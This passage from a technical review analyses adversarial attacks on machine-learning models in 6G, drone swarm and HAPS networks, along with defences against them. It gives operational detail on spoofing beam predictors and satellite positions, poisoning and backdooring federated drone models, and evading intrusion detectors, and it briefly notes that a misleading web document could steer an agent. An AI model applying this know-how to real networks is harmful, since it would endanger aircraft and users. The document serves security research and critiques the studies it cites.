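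At −20 dB, the total perturbation is 1 percent of the measured strength, or about 0.04 dB if spread evenly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they tested are too fine for typical hardware to resolve. Those results show how sensitive the network is, but a real receiver might not register the perturbation.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (Catak, Catak and Moldsvor, 2021) describes an attack on a model that predicts beamforming vectors, the sets of phase shifts that form each beam. Several base stations receive a user's pilot through broad antenna patterns and pass it to a central model, which predicts the data rate that each vector would give. The attack used FGSM, with the maximum change to each input value set between 0.01 and 0.1 on the model's input scale. The mean squared error of the predictions rose about 40 times, from 0.00021 to 0.00843,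 which makes the typical error about six times larger. Here too, the perturbation was added to stored data, without modelling a channel from the attacker.

An extended study, *Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021), converts such errors into data rates. With a budget of 0.1, the rate fell by 4 to 12 percent in three ray-traced scenarios, and even a budget of 0.5 reduced it by no more than 17 percent. The study describes the attacked system's rate as "inoperable", which these figures don't support. Its conventional baseline achieved a rate 2 to 8 percent below the unattacked model's, so switching to it could limit an operator's loss, provided the attack did not disturb it too. Neither study compared FGSM with random changes of equal size. Both tested adversarial training as a defence, and *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction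 Models* (2022) added defensive distillation, which a later section covers.

Khan and colleagues give the clearest recent figures. They simulated a 28 GHz base station in a ray-traced model of downtown Boston and added the perturbation to the signal strengths that phones report. The table shows how often the undefended model's first choice was the best beam and how often its top three choices included it.

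| PSR | First choice, attacker has the model | Top three, attacker has the model | First choice, attacker uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.3% | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| −20 dB | 79.5% | 85.1% | 81.8% |
| −10 dB | 45.5% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| 0 dB | 4.7% | 18.8% | 7.2% |

Attacks built using the surrogate model did almost as much damage as those built using the real model, but the attacker trained the surrogate on the victim's own training data. Trying the top three beams instead of one recovered little of the lost performance. The comparison also doesn't include random errors of the same size as the adversarial ones.

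These PSR values understate the radio power needed. Khan and colleagues calculate the ratio from the squares of the reported strengths, which are already powers, so their −20 dB allows a 10 percent change in the strengths. An unsynchronised transmitter would need about −10 dB in received power to cause that change, and about −5 dB to cause the change allowed by their −10 dB. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which a directional jammer causes the model to receive strengths unlike those in its training data.

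A conventional sweep is also vulnerable. The attacker can transmit a copy of the pilot while the base station is testing a wrong beam, and make that beam appear strongest by matching the received power of the best one. With the powers in the earlier downlink budget, an attacker 1 km from the user with a clear path would need to transmit at 24 dBm (250 mW). Removing the learned predictor would therefore not prevent attacks on beam selection, although attacking the predictor may take less power.

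### Cameras, flight data and language models

Several groups have tried to avoid most radio measurements by predicting a drone's beam from sensor data. *Empower Low-Altitude Economy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines images from a camera at the base station with the drone's position, height, distance and posture. *Predictive Beamforming in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses images, position and motion. *BeamVLM for Low-altitude Economy* (Kou, You and colleagues, 2026) gives eight camera frames and a fixed written instruction to a vision-language model, which writes out the next five beam numbers as text. *Agentic AI for Embodied-enhanced Beam Prediction in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to choose the data and settings for a separate predictor.

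| Predictor | Beams | How often it chose the best beam |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Camera 88.6%, satellite position 57.0%, posture 24.1%, all inputs nearly 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 64 | All inputs 79.7% |
| Kou and colleagues | 32 | Next step 83.3%, five steps ahead 71.4% |
| Hao and colleagues | 64 | Flight data 84.1%, images 91.8%, both 96.6% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the codebooks and prediction tasks differ. All four groups used the same public recordings of one drone and one 60 GHz ground station with 16 antennas, so these results don't show how the models would perform at another site.

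The new inputs give an attacker routes that need no radio waveform:

| Input | Source | Possible route for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Base station | A decoy drone, a pattern painted on a drone, or a bright light aimed at the lens |
| Position, height and speed | The drone's report | A captured drone, or false satellite-navigation signals |
| Posture | The drone's motion sensors | A captured drone |
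| Written instruction | Operator's software | Access to that software |
| Documents from the internet | A search by Hao and colleagues' planning agent | A misleading document that the agent retrieves |

None of these four papers tests an adversarial attack on a multi-sensor beam predictor for drones, and no one else seems to have published such a test. The attack routes in the table are therefore possibilities with unknown success rates.

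A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't reach it as well. Li and colleagues' model has several kinds of input but only two sources, the base station's camera and the drone. A captured drone could falsify its position, height, distance and posture consistently. The camera images would still be genuine, and the model is almost as accurate with genuine images alone as with all its inputs. If the attacker fooled the camera instead, the model could at best reach the 73.4 percent accuracy that it achieves from position, height and distance without images. Even that would require it to detect that the image was false. The model weights its inputs partly by signs of quality, so a sharp picture of a decoy might receive a high weight.

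Hao and colleagues' system can stop using the camera altogether when the images are too blurred. This is sensible after an ordinary fault, but an attacker who controls the drone could dazzle the camera to make the system rely on flight data that the attacker can falsify.

The published tests closest to an attack on beam selection cover faulty sensors. Hosseini and colleagues removed or blurred camera images, thinned out laser scanner data, and made satellite-based position readings drift or freeze. Training on such faults raised accuracy by 32 percentage points when the scanner was missing and the camera was blurred. However, their position errors pointed in random directions. An attacker would choose the direction that moves the beam furthest and keep the false track smooth. The frozen position is the most similar to an attack, because an attacker could cause the same fault by replaying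 an old report.

The position error an attacker needs grows with distance. At 100 m, a false position about 13 m to one side puts the drone in a null of the 16-antenna ground station. For a HAPS directly overhead with the 64-antenna array, the error must be 625 m, which a plausibility check is more likely to catch. The camera designs don't transfer easily to a HAPS. Kou and colleagues shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels. From 20 km, an ordinary camera with a 90-degree field of view sees a strip 40 km wide, so each pixel would cover about 180 m, far too coarse to show a drone.

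### Lost links, repeated searches and interference

A user in a null loses the link, but the phone can detect the failure quickly because it keeps measuring pilots on its current beam. If the network configures the phone to check every 20 ms and declare a failure after three bad results, for example, detection takes up to about 60 ms. A new sweep of 64 beams adds at least 5 ms. If the base station instead reruns the same predictor while the attack continues, the link may fail again.

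Full sweeps break that cycle but take time that the cell could use to send data. At 10 ms per 128-beam sweep, five forced sweeps a second take up 5 percent of the cell's time. All users can measure the same sweep, so they share this overhead.

A smaller error can last much longer because the link stays up. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, a beam 3.9 dB below the best one cuts the theoretical rate by about 19 percent. A sudden drop of that size would look unusual on a HAPS link in clear weather, but on a drone link a banked turn could cause it. Measuring the current beam doesn't show whether another would be better, so the base station also has to test neighbouring beams. Two extra pilots take 0.16 ms and would expose the error unless the attacker falsified them too. Without such checks, a system that trusted Hao and colleagues' five-second forecasts could keep a wrong beam for all five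 seconds, in which time a drone at 20 m/s would fly 100 m.

A misdirected beam can also harm other users. Suppose a HAPS serves two users on the same frequency with adjacent orthogonal beams, and the second user is at the centre of their beam. Normally the second user is in a null of the first user's beam. If an attack moves the first user's beam onto the second user at equal power, the interference becomes as strong as the second user's own signal, and their theoretical rate falls from 6.7 bit/s/Hz, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, to about 1 bit/s/Hz. A dishonest subscriber in the first user's position could cause this by falsifying their own measurements, but they would lose service. The second user's phone would measure the interference at once, but searching for a better beam would not help because its own beam would still be correct.

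## Attacks on drone swarms and flying ad hoc networks

The effects of false reports can spread further in a flying ad hoc network (FANET) than in a cellular network, where a phone that sends them mainly affects its own cell. This is because each drone in a FANET uses its neighbours' reports to choose routes, work out its position and avoid collisions, and then sends out reports of its own.

### Why a captured drone is hard to spot

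A captured drone still holds valid keys, so its neighbours accept its false reports. Constantly changing links also make the attack harder to detect. If the radios reach 500 m and two drones pass in opposite directions at 20 m/s each, they stay in range for at most 25 seconds. That leaves little time to compare a neighbour's claims with its behaviour, and a neighbour that vanishes or changes its route looks normal.

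Few studies examine attacks on whole groups of drones. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Joint Secure Mechanism of Multi-task Learning For A UAV Team*, note that earlier research on false data mostly aimed to protect a single drone's flight path. They propose a machine-learning system that detects false data across a team, locates the source and compensates for it. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, write that researchers often study attacks on each network layer separately, although a false report can cross several layers.

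### How a false report spreads

Suppose each drone tells its neighbours how many hops it is from the gateway, and each chooses the neighbour with the shortest route. A captured drone is five hops away but reports one. Drone B is a neighbour of the captured drone, E is a neighbour of B, and F is a neighbour of E.

| Drone | Hops to the gateway before the attack | New route on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
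| B | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches to the captured drone and reports 2 |
| E | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Switches to B and reports 3 |
| F | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Keeps its old route |

E has never exchanged a message with the captured drone. It acted on a correctly signed report from B, which B had calculated properly from a false input. The false route spreads until it reaches drones whose true route is at least as short. The captured drone can then delay or discard everything B and E send. The attack does not require a trained model, so a conventional routing protocol needs the same test as a learned one.

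Positions spread differently. Suppose the drones have lost satellite navigation, and each estimates its position by averaging what its neighbours' reported positions imply. If $N_i$ is the set of drone $i$'s neighbours, its position error $e_i$ follows

$$e_i\leftarrow\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}e_j .$$

Suppose a captured drone reports a position that is 60 m off, and the other drones update their position estimates by averaging over their neighbours. If a drone has three neighbours, one of which is the captured drone, its own error is 20 m after one update. If that drone is in turn one of three neighbours of another drone, the other drone's error is about 7 m after the next update. Because the captured drone never corrects its report, every drone's error in a connected group eventually reaches 60 m despite the averaging.

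The drones are most at risk of colliding with each other before they all have the same error. Once they do, their spacing is correct, although the whole group may be heading for a building. After the first two updates, the errors of B and E differ by 13 m, so the two could collide if they were flying 10 m apart. If satellite navigation still works, it limits how far the error spreads. When each drone gives half the weight to its own correct satellite position, the error is at most 30 m one hop from the captured drone and 15 m two hops away.

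### Poisoning a model that drones train together

Federated learning lets drones train one model without sharing their recordings. In each round, a coordinator, which could be a HAPS, sends out the current weights $w_t$. Drone $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ recordings and returns the change in the weights, $\Delta_k$. The coordinator averages the changes:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad n=\sum_k n_k .$$

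A captured drone can mislabel its recordings before training on them, or it can invent the weight change it sends, which gives the attacker more control. The honest drones' changes are small late in training, so with $K$ drones and equal amounts of data, the attacker can move the model from its current weights $w_t$ to any weights $w^{*}$ by sending roughly $K(w^{*}-w_t)$. Every drone receives the poisoned model in the next round, including those that were never in radio range of the captured one.

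In a group of ten, such a change is ten times as large as the shift it produces, which makes it easy to notice. If the coordinator caps the length of each change at $c$, one drone can shift the model by at most $c/K$ per round. The attack then takes longer, and the honest drones may undo it, because the poisoned weights do worse on their recordings. They are less likely to undo a backdoor, because their recordings don't contain the trigger and training on them does little to remove it.

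The attacker can also lie about how much data the captured drone has. If nine honest drones have 1,000 recordings each and the captured drone reports 9,000, its change gets half the total weight. Spotting the captured drone is harder than spotting a compromised machine in a data centre, because a drone over a harbour and one over a forest send different changes even when both are honest. Some federated systems also encrypt the individual changes to protect privacy, so the coordinator sees only their sum and cannot tell which drone sent a poisoned change.

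Groups of agents that learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning are similarly vulnerable. *BLAST* (2025) presents a stealthy backdoor attack on such systems, and *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) is about attacks through a minority of the agents.

A backdoor could disrupt task offloading in a drone group. A drone with little battery left passes calculations to a neighbour, and a learned policy chooses which one. A certain pattern of reported queue lengths could trigger the backdoor and make the policy send every task to the same drone. If five drones each send it two tasks a second and it can process four a second, its backlog grows by six a second, and after ten seconds a new task waits 15 seconds. Any captured drone in the group could activate the backdoor by reporting those queue lengths.

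### Evading an intrusion detector

An intrusion detector is meant to catch false data by looking for unusual network traffic or flight behaviour. *Intrusion Detection Systems for Flying Ad-hoc Networks* (2023) surveys many detectors that use machine learning. An attacker can try to alter the traffic or flight records that such a detector checks so that it raises no alarm.

Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues, in *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, tested this with data from a small Tello drone, which they flew over a 10-foot-square mat while a second computer intercepted its Wi-Fi link. The attacker altered the sensor readings on their way to the controller, then altered the returning commands to match. The drone ended up 10 units off course. The paper gives this as one foot, but the mat's dimensions imply about a third of that. Either distance is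 far too small to affect the coverage of a base station at 100 m, though the deviation grew with flight time.

The researchers then trained detectors on 34 network features, 31 flight features, or both. They altered the records with FGSM, the basic iterative method (which applies FGSM repeatedly), and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the detectors trained on both feature sets.

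| Detector | No evasion | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | Not applicable |
| Feedforward network | 91.4 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Recurrent network | 98.4 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| Transformer | 98.9 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Proposed ensemble | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |

The first four detectors lost about 20 percent on average, and the ensemble lost about 3 percent. Combining network and flight data contributed little to that improvement, because the ensemble lost only 3.6 percent with flight data alone and 4.0 percent with network data alone. Without evasion, however, the ensemble makes five times as many errors as the Transformer.

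The ensemble differs from the other four detectors in both structure and training. It passes records through a Transformer and then a recurrent network, and it trains only on normal flights. It reconstructs each record and raises an alarm if the error is large. The other detectors learned from labelled examples of normal and attacked flights. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the different training, and the paper has no test that separates the effects of structure and training. It also doesn't specify which loss the attacks used against the ensemble, which has no class scores. An adaptive attacker would look for a malicious record that the ensemble reconstructs well.

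In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues used the same drone data to test attackers without access to the detector's internals. Some attacks used a surrogate model trained on another Tello dataset, while others queried the detector itself. Among the query attacks, zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient from the detector's scores, and the boundary attack can work from its decisions alone. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector caught.

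| Detector | Ordinary false data | Surrogate, fast gradient | Surrogate, Carlini-Wagner | Queries, boundary attack | Queries, zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Support vector machine | 95.9 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 40.5 | 36.1 |
| Feedforward network | 99.4 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 47.5 |
| Convolutional network | 99.7 | 54.2 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Recurrent network | 99.6 | 68.6 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 32.0 |

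The paper's results don't support its conclusion that query attacks consistently do more damage than surrogate attacks. Against the feedforward network, the boundary attack, a query attack, did less damage than either surrogate attack. The abstract also misreports 67 percent as the gap between query and surrogate attacks, when it is the recurrent network's drop from ordinary false data to zeroth-order queries.

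Aboelmagd and colleagues consider query attacks the more realistic threat, but this is doubtful when the attacker is an outsider. Estimating one full gradient over 65 features takes 130 queries, the attacker has to see the detector's scores, and any query the detector catches may alert the operator. Someone who has captured a drone with the detector on board could make those queries in private, but could probably also copy the model.

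Both studies use little data. Richeson and colleagues had ten files from normal flights and ten from attacked ones, all from one drone, one mat and one type of attack. Records from the same flight closely resemble one another, and the features include frame numbers and timestamps. Unless the researchers held out whole flights for testing, a detector could score well by recognising the flight rather than the attack. The surrogate dataset is larger, with 35 normal and 40 attacked flights, but it has 53 features instead of 65, and the paper doesn't explain how a perturbation calculated for one format can be applied to the other.

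It is also unclear whether a drone could have produced the altered records. Both studies set the FGSM limit at 0.5, which in Aboelmagd and colleagues' scaled data is half a standard deviation for every feature. Those features include device addresses, sequence numbers and a checksum calculated from the rest of the frame. If an attacker changes another field without recalculating the checksum, the receiver discards the frame. Position, speed and acceleration also have to agree. If an attack moves the position 20 cm one way in one record and 20 cm the other way a tenth of a second later, the two positions imply an extra 4 m/s of speed. Aboelmagd and colleagues argue that the altered values stay within their normal range, but such values can still be inconsistent with one another. Neither study checked whether the altered records were valid traffic or described a possible flight, and neither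 tried random changes of the same size.

Two further details cast doubt on the numbers. The attack formulas in both papers start from a normal record. If the experiments did the same, some of the "missed attacks" were harmless records with small changes. In the black-box study, the convolutional network's false alarm rate also varied from 0.2 to 39.5 percent between evasion attacks. It should have stayed the same, because it depends on the normal records that made up half of each test set, and the attacks should not have changed those. The results show that these detectors are sensitive to altered inputs, but they don't reliably show how often a real attacker would escape detection.

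### Wasted flights and lost service

An attacker can also make a drone waste its flight time. *Resilient Path Planning for UAVs in Data Collection under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and Gursoy, 2023) simulated a drone that learns a route for collecting data from ground sensors while a jammer interferes. The jammer either stayed on the ground or followed the drone through the air using its own learned policy. Both types of jammer significantly reduced the drone's performance. Training the drone with a simulated jammer and requiring a stronger signal before it connected restored performance to nearly its level without jamming.

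In a related simulation in *Robust and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for UAV Path Planning in IoT Networks* (2023), a jammer caused a drone to take a long, curved route, which made it more likely to miss its deadline and leave some data uncollected. The detour came partly from the drone's training, which rewarded it for keeping away from the jammer to avoid a collision and reduce interference. An attacker might cause a similar detour by broadcasting the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist, although the simulation did not test this.

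Attackers can also pose as users. Wang and Gursoy's drone serves one sensor at a time, choosing the one with the strongest signal among those that still have data to send. A fake sensor with a strong transmitter that never runs out of data would therefore keep the connection for as long as the drone stayed nearby. Holding a drone with a 30-minute battery for five minutes would waste a sixth of its flight. The drone would be in no danger, and its flight log might look normal. Limiting the time spent with each sensor would contain the damage unless the attacker used several identities.

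### False observations and collisions

Attacks on collision avoidance put the aircraft itself at risk. *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) simulates a drone flying to a target among eight moving obstacles. The drone's policy takes as input the relative positions of the target and the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. Other aircraft broadcast their positions and velocities over ADS-B, which has no encryption or authentication, so a false broadcast can reach the policy directly.

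The researchers attacked the policy in two ways. A white-box attacker used 50 steps of PGD to alter the observations, and a spoofer added a constant error to the drone's satellite position. The defence starts with a policy trained against an adversary that interferes with its actions. It then trains this policy on false observations that become stronger in stages. During that training it tracks the temporal-difference error,

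$$r+\gamma\,Q(o',a')-Q(o,a),$$

where $Q$ is the network's prediction of future reward, $r$ is the reward just received, $o$ and $a$ are the observation and action, $o'$ and $a'$ are the next ones, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The defence adjusts $Q$ so that the spread of these errors stays close to that of the previous stage. The aim is to stop stronger attacks from distorting the predictions that guide the policy.

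The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation, where values closer to zero are better. PGD's limit is in standard deviations of the inputs.

| Policy | PGD, limit 4 | PGD, limit 5 | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −52.9 ± 12.4 | −50.6 ± 9.4 | −71.2 ± 8.3 |
| Four existing robust or adversarially trained policies | −55.7 to −89.0 | −54.4 to −73.2 | −248.0 to −363.1 |
| Proposed defence | −49.4 ± 10.7 | −47.8 ± 8.9 | −60.1 ± 11.4 |

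The defence beat the ordinary policy by only about 3 points under PGD, well within one standard deviation, and by 11 points under spoofing. The paper also reports over 30 percent fewer conflicts (unsafe approaches to obstacles) than with the ordinary policy. The four existing policies did badly under spoofing, which is the most useful result for an assessor. Training against one kind of disturbance made the drone much worse at handling another.

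The PGD results provide little evidence about small perturbations. A shift of four standard deviations in every input is very large, and a basic plausibility check might catch it. Five of the six policies did better at the higher limit, even though it allows every perturbation that the lower limit does, so PGD probably did not find the worst case. The results table has no run without an attack, so it doesn't show how much the attacks reduced reward.

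The paper's later version, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, reports that under constant spoofing the defended policy succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of missions, compared with 20 to 24 percent for the best existing robust policy. Success means reaching the target within 500 steps, which the paper states is not a measure of safety. The researchers chose the final policy from three candidates by how well each avoided conflicts, which may have inflated the result if they used the same tests for selection and evaluation. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a defence that instead switches between several robust policies during flight according to how well each has recently performed.

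The clearest evidence of danger comes from Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*. This simulation includes the drone's flight dynamics and the filter that combines satellite positions with motion-sensor data. The filter predicts the next satellite position and compares it with the one received. If $y$ is the difference and $S$ its expected covariance, the filter flags a position when $y^{\top}S^{-1}y$ exceeds a threshold. An attacker who keeps each false position below the threshold can still move the estimate. A small position error $\delta$ changes the drone's command by about

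$$\Delta a\approx J\,G\,K\,\delta ,$$

where $K$ is how far the filter moves its estimate, $G$ is how that changes the policy's observation, and $J$ is how the policy responds. The most harmful $\delta$ is the one that this chain turns into the worst command, and it need not be large.

Panda searched for spoofing strategies that lowered the drone's reward while triggering few alarms.

| Condition | Missions completed |
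|---|---|
| No attack | About 98% |
| Goal-opposing error | About 67% |
| Sinusoidal error | About 59% |
| Additive error | About 45% |
| Optimised spoofing | 28–29% |

The median collision rate rose from 2 percent without an attack to 70–72 percent under optimised spoofing, so nearly all the failed missions ended in a collision. Four detectors monitoring the filter were little better than guessing. Two recurrent networks monitoring the flight raised an alarm in only 10 to 15 percent of attacked flights, although they caught the sinusoidal attack almost every time. The additive error is a partial control because it was also hard to detect at the filter but did less damage.

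The attacker in this test had unusual advantages. The search ran the victim's policy through many simulated flights, so a real attacker would need a good simulator and a copy of the policy, perhaps from a captured drone. During the flight, the attacker would also have to track the drone and continuously adjust the false satellite signal.

Panda's other aircraft follow set patterns and don't react to the drone. In a real swarm, a spoofed drone would also broadcast its false position, and its neighbours would steer around the wrong point. If two drones 15 m apart each have an 8 m error in opposite directions, they could appear to be 31 m apart. Spoofing a whole group is harder than spoofing one drone, because receivers that lock on to the same simple spoofer all calculate the same position. The drones could notice this if they also measure the distances between them. Drones that navigate by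 camera face other attacks, such as printed patterns that make an object detector miss an obstacle.

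## Hardening the models and testing whether the hardening holds

Most of the attacks described so far targeted unprotected models. Operators can harden a model in several ways, but the tests of these defences tend to be weak, even though the published results often look excellent. Many researchers calculate an attack on the unprotected model, add the defence and find that the attack no longer works. A real attacker who learned of the defence could respond with an adaptive attack, which is recalculated against the defended system.

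### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. For each batch of inputs, the designer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, keeps the correct labels on the perturbed inputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on clean and perturbed inputs together:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

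The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training over the weights $\theta$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the importance of accuracy on clean inputs.

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient calculations for each weight update, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished model is no larger or slower than the original, so a drone can run it just as easily. The operator can retrain it on the ground and send the new weights to a HAPS over the feeder link. The main drawbacks are some loss of clean accuracy and weaker protection against attacks unlike those used in training.

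### Defensive distillation

Distillation uses two networks. The first, called the teacher, learns from ordinary labels. During its training, a temperature $T$ divides the raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)} .$$

A high temperature $T$ spreads the probability over several classes. The designer then trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature, and sets $T$ to 1 when deploying it.

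This last step makes the gradients tiny. Suppose that at $T=20$ the student gives one class a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent. Their scores then differ by $20\ln 99\approx92$. At $T=1$, that difference gives the less likely class a probability of about $10^{-40}$, and a processor using single precision may round the gradient of the loss to zero. FGSM and PGD then have no gradient to follow, even though the decision boundary may have hardly moved. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem by using the raw scores, and in 2017 they used it to defeat distilled image classifiers. Distillation requires two rounds of training but no extra computation in flight.

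### Denoisers, ensembles, detectors and smoothing

A denoiser is a model meant to remove adversarial perturbations from an input before the main model receives it. Designers typically train it on pairs of perturbed and clean inputs to recover the clean version, and include unperturbed inputs so that it learns to leave them unchanged. The main model does not have to be retrained, but a denoiser that is too strong also removes detail the main model needs.

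An ensemble combines the scores of several models, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest. The benefit depends on how similar their gradients are. In the linear approximation, if $K$ models have equally long gradients and the cosine of the angle between any two is $\rho$, the gradient of their average is shorter by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}} .$$

With five models and $\rho=0.5$, the attacker needs only 2.2 dB more power, while the defender does five times the computation. The attacker would need 7 dB more if the gradients were unrelated, but the success of surrogate attacks suggests that models trained for the same task usually have related gradients.

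An attack detector is a separate network that classifies each input as clean or attacked, so the receiver can discard a suspicious block or send it for repair. False alarms are a serious problem for a receiver that makes thousands of decisions a second. At a million samples per second, a detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of clean 128-sample blocks raises about 234 false alarms a second.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Designers usually train the classifier on noisy inputs so that it can classify the noisy copies more accurately. Smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee, worked out at the end of this section, but the noise reduces accuracy.

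| Defence | Cost in clean accuracy | Extra computation in flight | Retraining | Suitable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually some, depending on $\lambda$ | None | Main model, at several times the usual cost | Drone or HAPS |
| Distillation | Varies, sometimes large | None | Teacher and student | Drone or HAPS |
| Denoiser | Grows with the strength of denoising | One extra network | Denoiser only | Small denoisers on either, large ones on a HAPS |
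| Ensemble of five | Often none | Four more models | All five models | HAPS, or a drone if the models are small |
| Detector | False alarms on clean inputs | One extra network | Detector, again when attacks change | Drone or HAPS |
| Smoothing | Grows with the noise | Hundreds of runs per decision for a useful guarantee | Main model, on noisy inputs | HAPS, for occasional decisions |

The last column is a judgement based on computing load, as none of the studies below tested a defence in flight.

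### Modulation classifiers

Recent work on modulation classifiers tries to protect against attacks the designer didn't anticipate. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. It combines five attack methods with eleven substitute networks to make 55 kinds of attack, and trains on 50 of them. For each one, the model takes a few gradient steps on some of the attacked signals. The training then adjusts the model's starting weights so that, after those few steps, it does better on the remaining signals.

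The researchers trained on one public dataset and tested on another with a harder simulated channel, which resembles the problem of moving a ground-trained model to an aircraft. To help the model adapt, they added a second network that predicts which dataset a signal came from, and trained the classifier to produce internal features that make those predictions fail. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels under attack for seven modulation schemes.

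| Training before deployment | No adaptation | 5 labelled signals per scheme | 10 labelled signals per scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Clean signals | 79.6 | 62.4 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Meta-learning | 53.6 | 46.5 | 39.1 |

Meta-learning helps, but the best model still mislabels 39 percent of signals, compared with 85.7 percent for random guessing. The comparison has no run without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from the new channel. The five test attacks are also less new than the paper suggests. The researchers held out only five of the 55 combinations, and each method appears in eleven, so the model had trained on every method.

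The approach's computing needs would suit an aircraft. The initial training took 610 seconds, compared with 420 for ordinary adversarial training. Adaptation then took 0.46 seconds and five labelled signals per scheme, whereas the adversarially trained model needed 1.75 seconds and 15 signals to reach similar accuracy. A HAPS base station would have labelled signals from its own users because it assigns their modulation, but a monitoring station would need another source.

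*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* describes a defence that first detects attacked signals. It then estimates a Shapley value for each of the 128 sample positions, which measures how much that position raises or lowers the score of the correct modulation scheme. The defence deletes the most harmful positions and fine-tunes the classifier on attacked signals shortened in this way.

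At the strongest setting tested, this raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points under FGSM, 51 under the basic iterative method and 34 under PGD. The detector correctly passed about 97 percent of clean signals, the rate used in the false-alarm example above. It was less accurate on Carlini-Wagner attacks than on PGD.

The defence needs 330 labelled examples of the current attack to find the harmful positions and 2,400 more for fine-tuning and validation, though the researchers propose generating those in advance. With 40 labelled signals instead of 330, accuracy fell by 8.7 percent at the strongest setting. The published procedure generates the attacked signals before fine-tuning the classifier, so the attacker never responds to the new classifier. A real attacker could change the waveform and concentrate its energy on the positions that remain.

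Liu and colleagues trained a generative denoiser on clean signals mixed with random noise, without using any attacks. The training input is $x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$, where $x$ is a clean signal and $\epsilon$ is noise, and the network learns to predict $x$. In use, the receiver gives the network the incoming signal and a value of $t$, which sets how clean the network assumes the signal is. At lower values of $t$, the network removes more of what it treats as noise. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent at three values of $t$. PGD, AutoAttack and the momentum method could change each input value by at most 0.1, and Carlini-Wagner ran at its strongest setting.

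| Attack | $t=0.90$ | $t=0.85$ (chosen) | $t=0.70$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 70.0 | 37.7 |
| PGD | 37.9 | 42.3 | 39.0 |
| PGD with momentum in its steps | 29.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| AutoAttack | 49.3 | 46.7 | 32.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.7 | 61.3 | 36.3 |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD, so it should do at least as much damage as PGD. At the chosen setting it did less, which suggests that Liu and colleagues targeted the classifier alone and added the denoiser afterwards. They do not report recalculating any attack with the denoiser included.

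The high Carlini-Wagner figure has a similar explanation. That attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the undefended classifier's decision boundary, so its result lies just past the boundary, and almost any processing can push it back. The momentum method did more damage, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its perturbations transferring better between models. An attack designed to defeat the denoiser would probably do even more damage.

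They also conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly, because an adversarially trained classifier reached only 32.1 percent under the strongest Carlini-Wagner attack. But their reported improvements imply that it reached no more than about 35 percent under PGD, the attack it was trained on, so it was weak against both. The denoiser has a larger lead under Carlini-Wagner mostly because it easily removes that attack's small perturbations.

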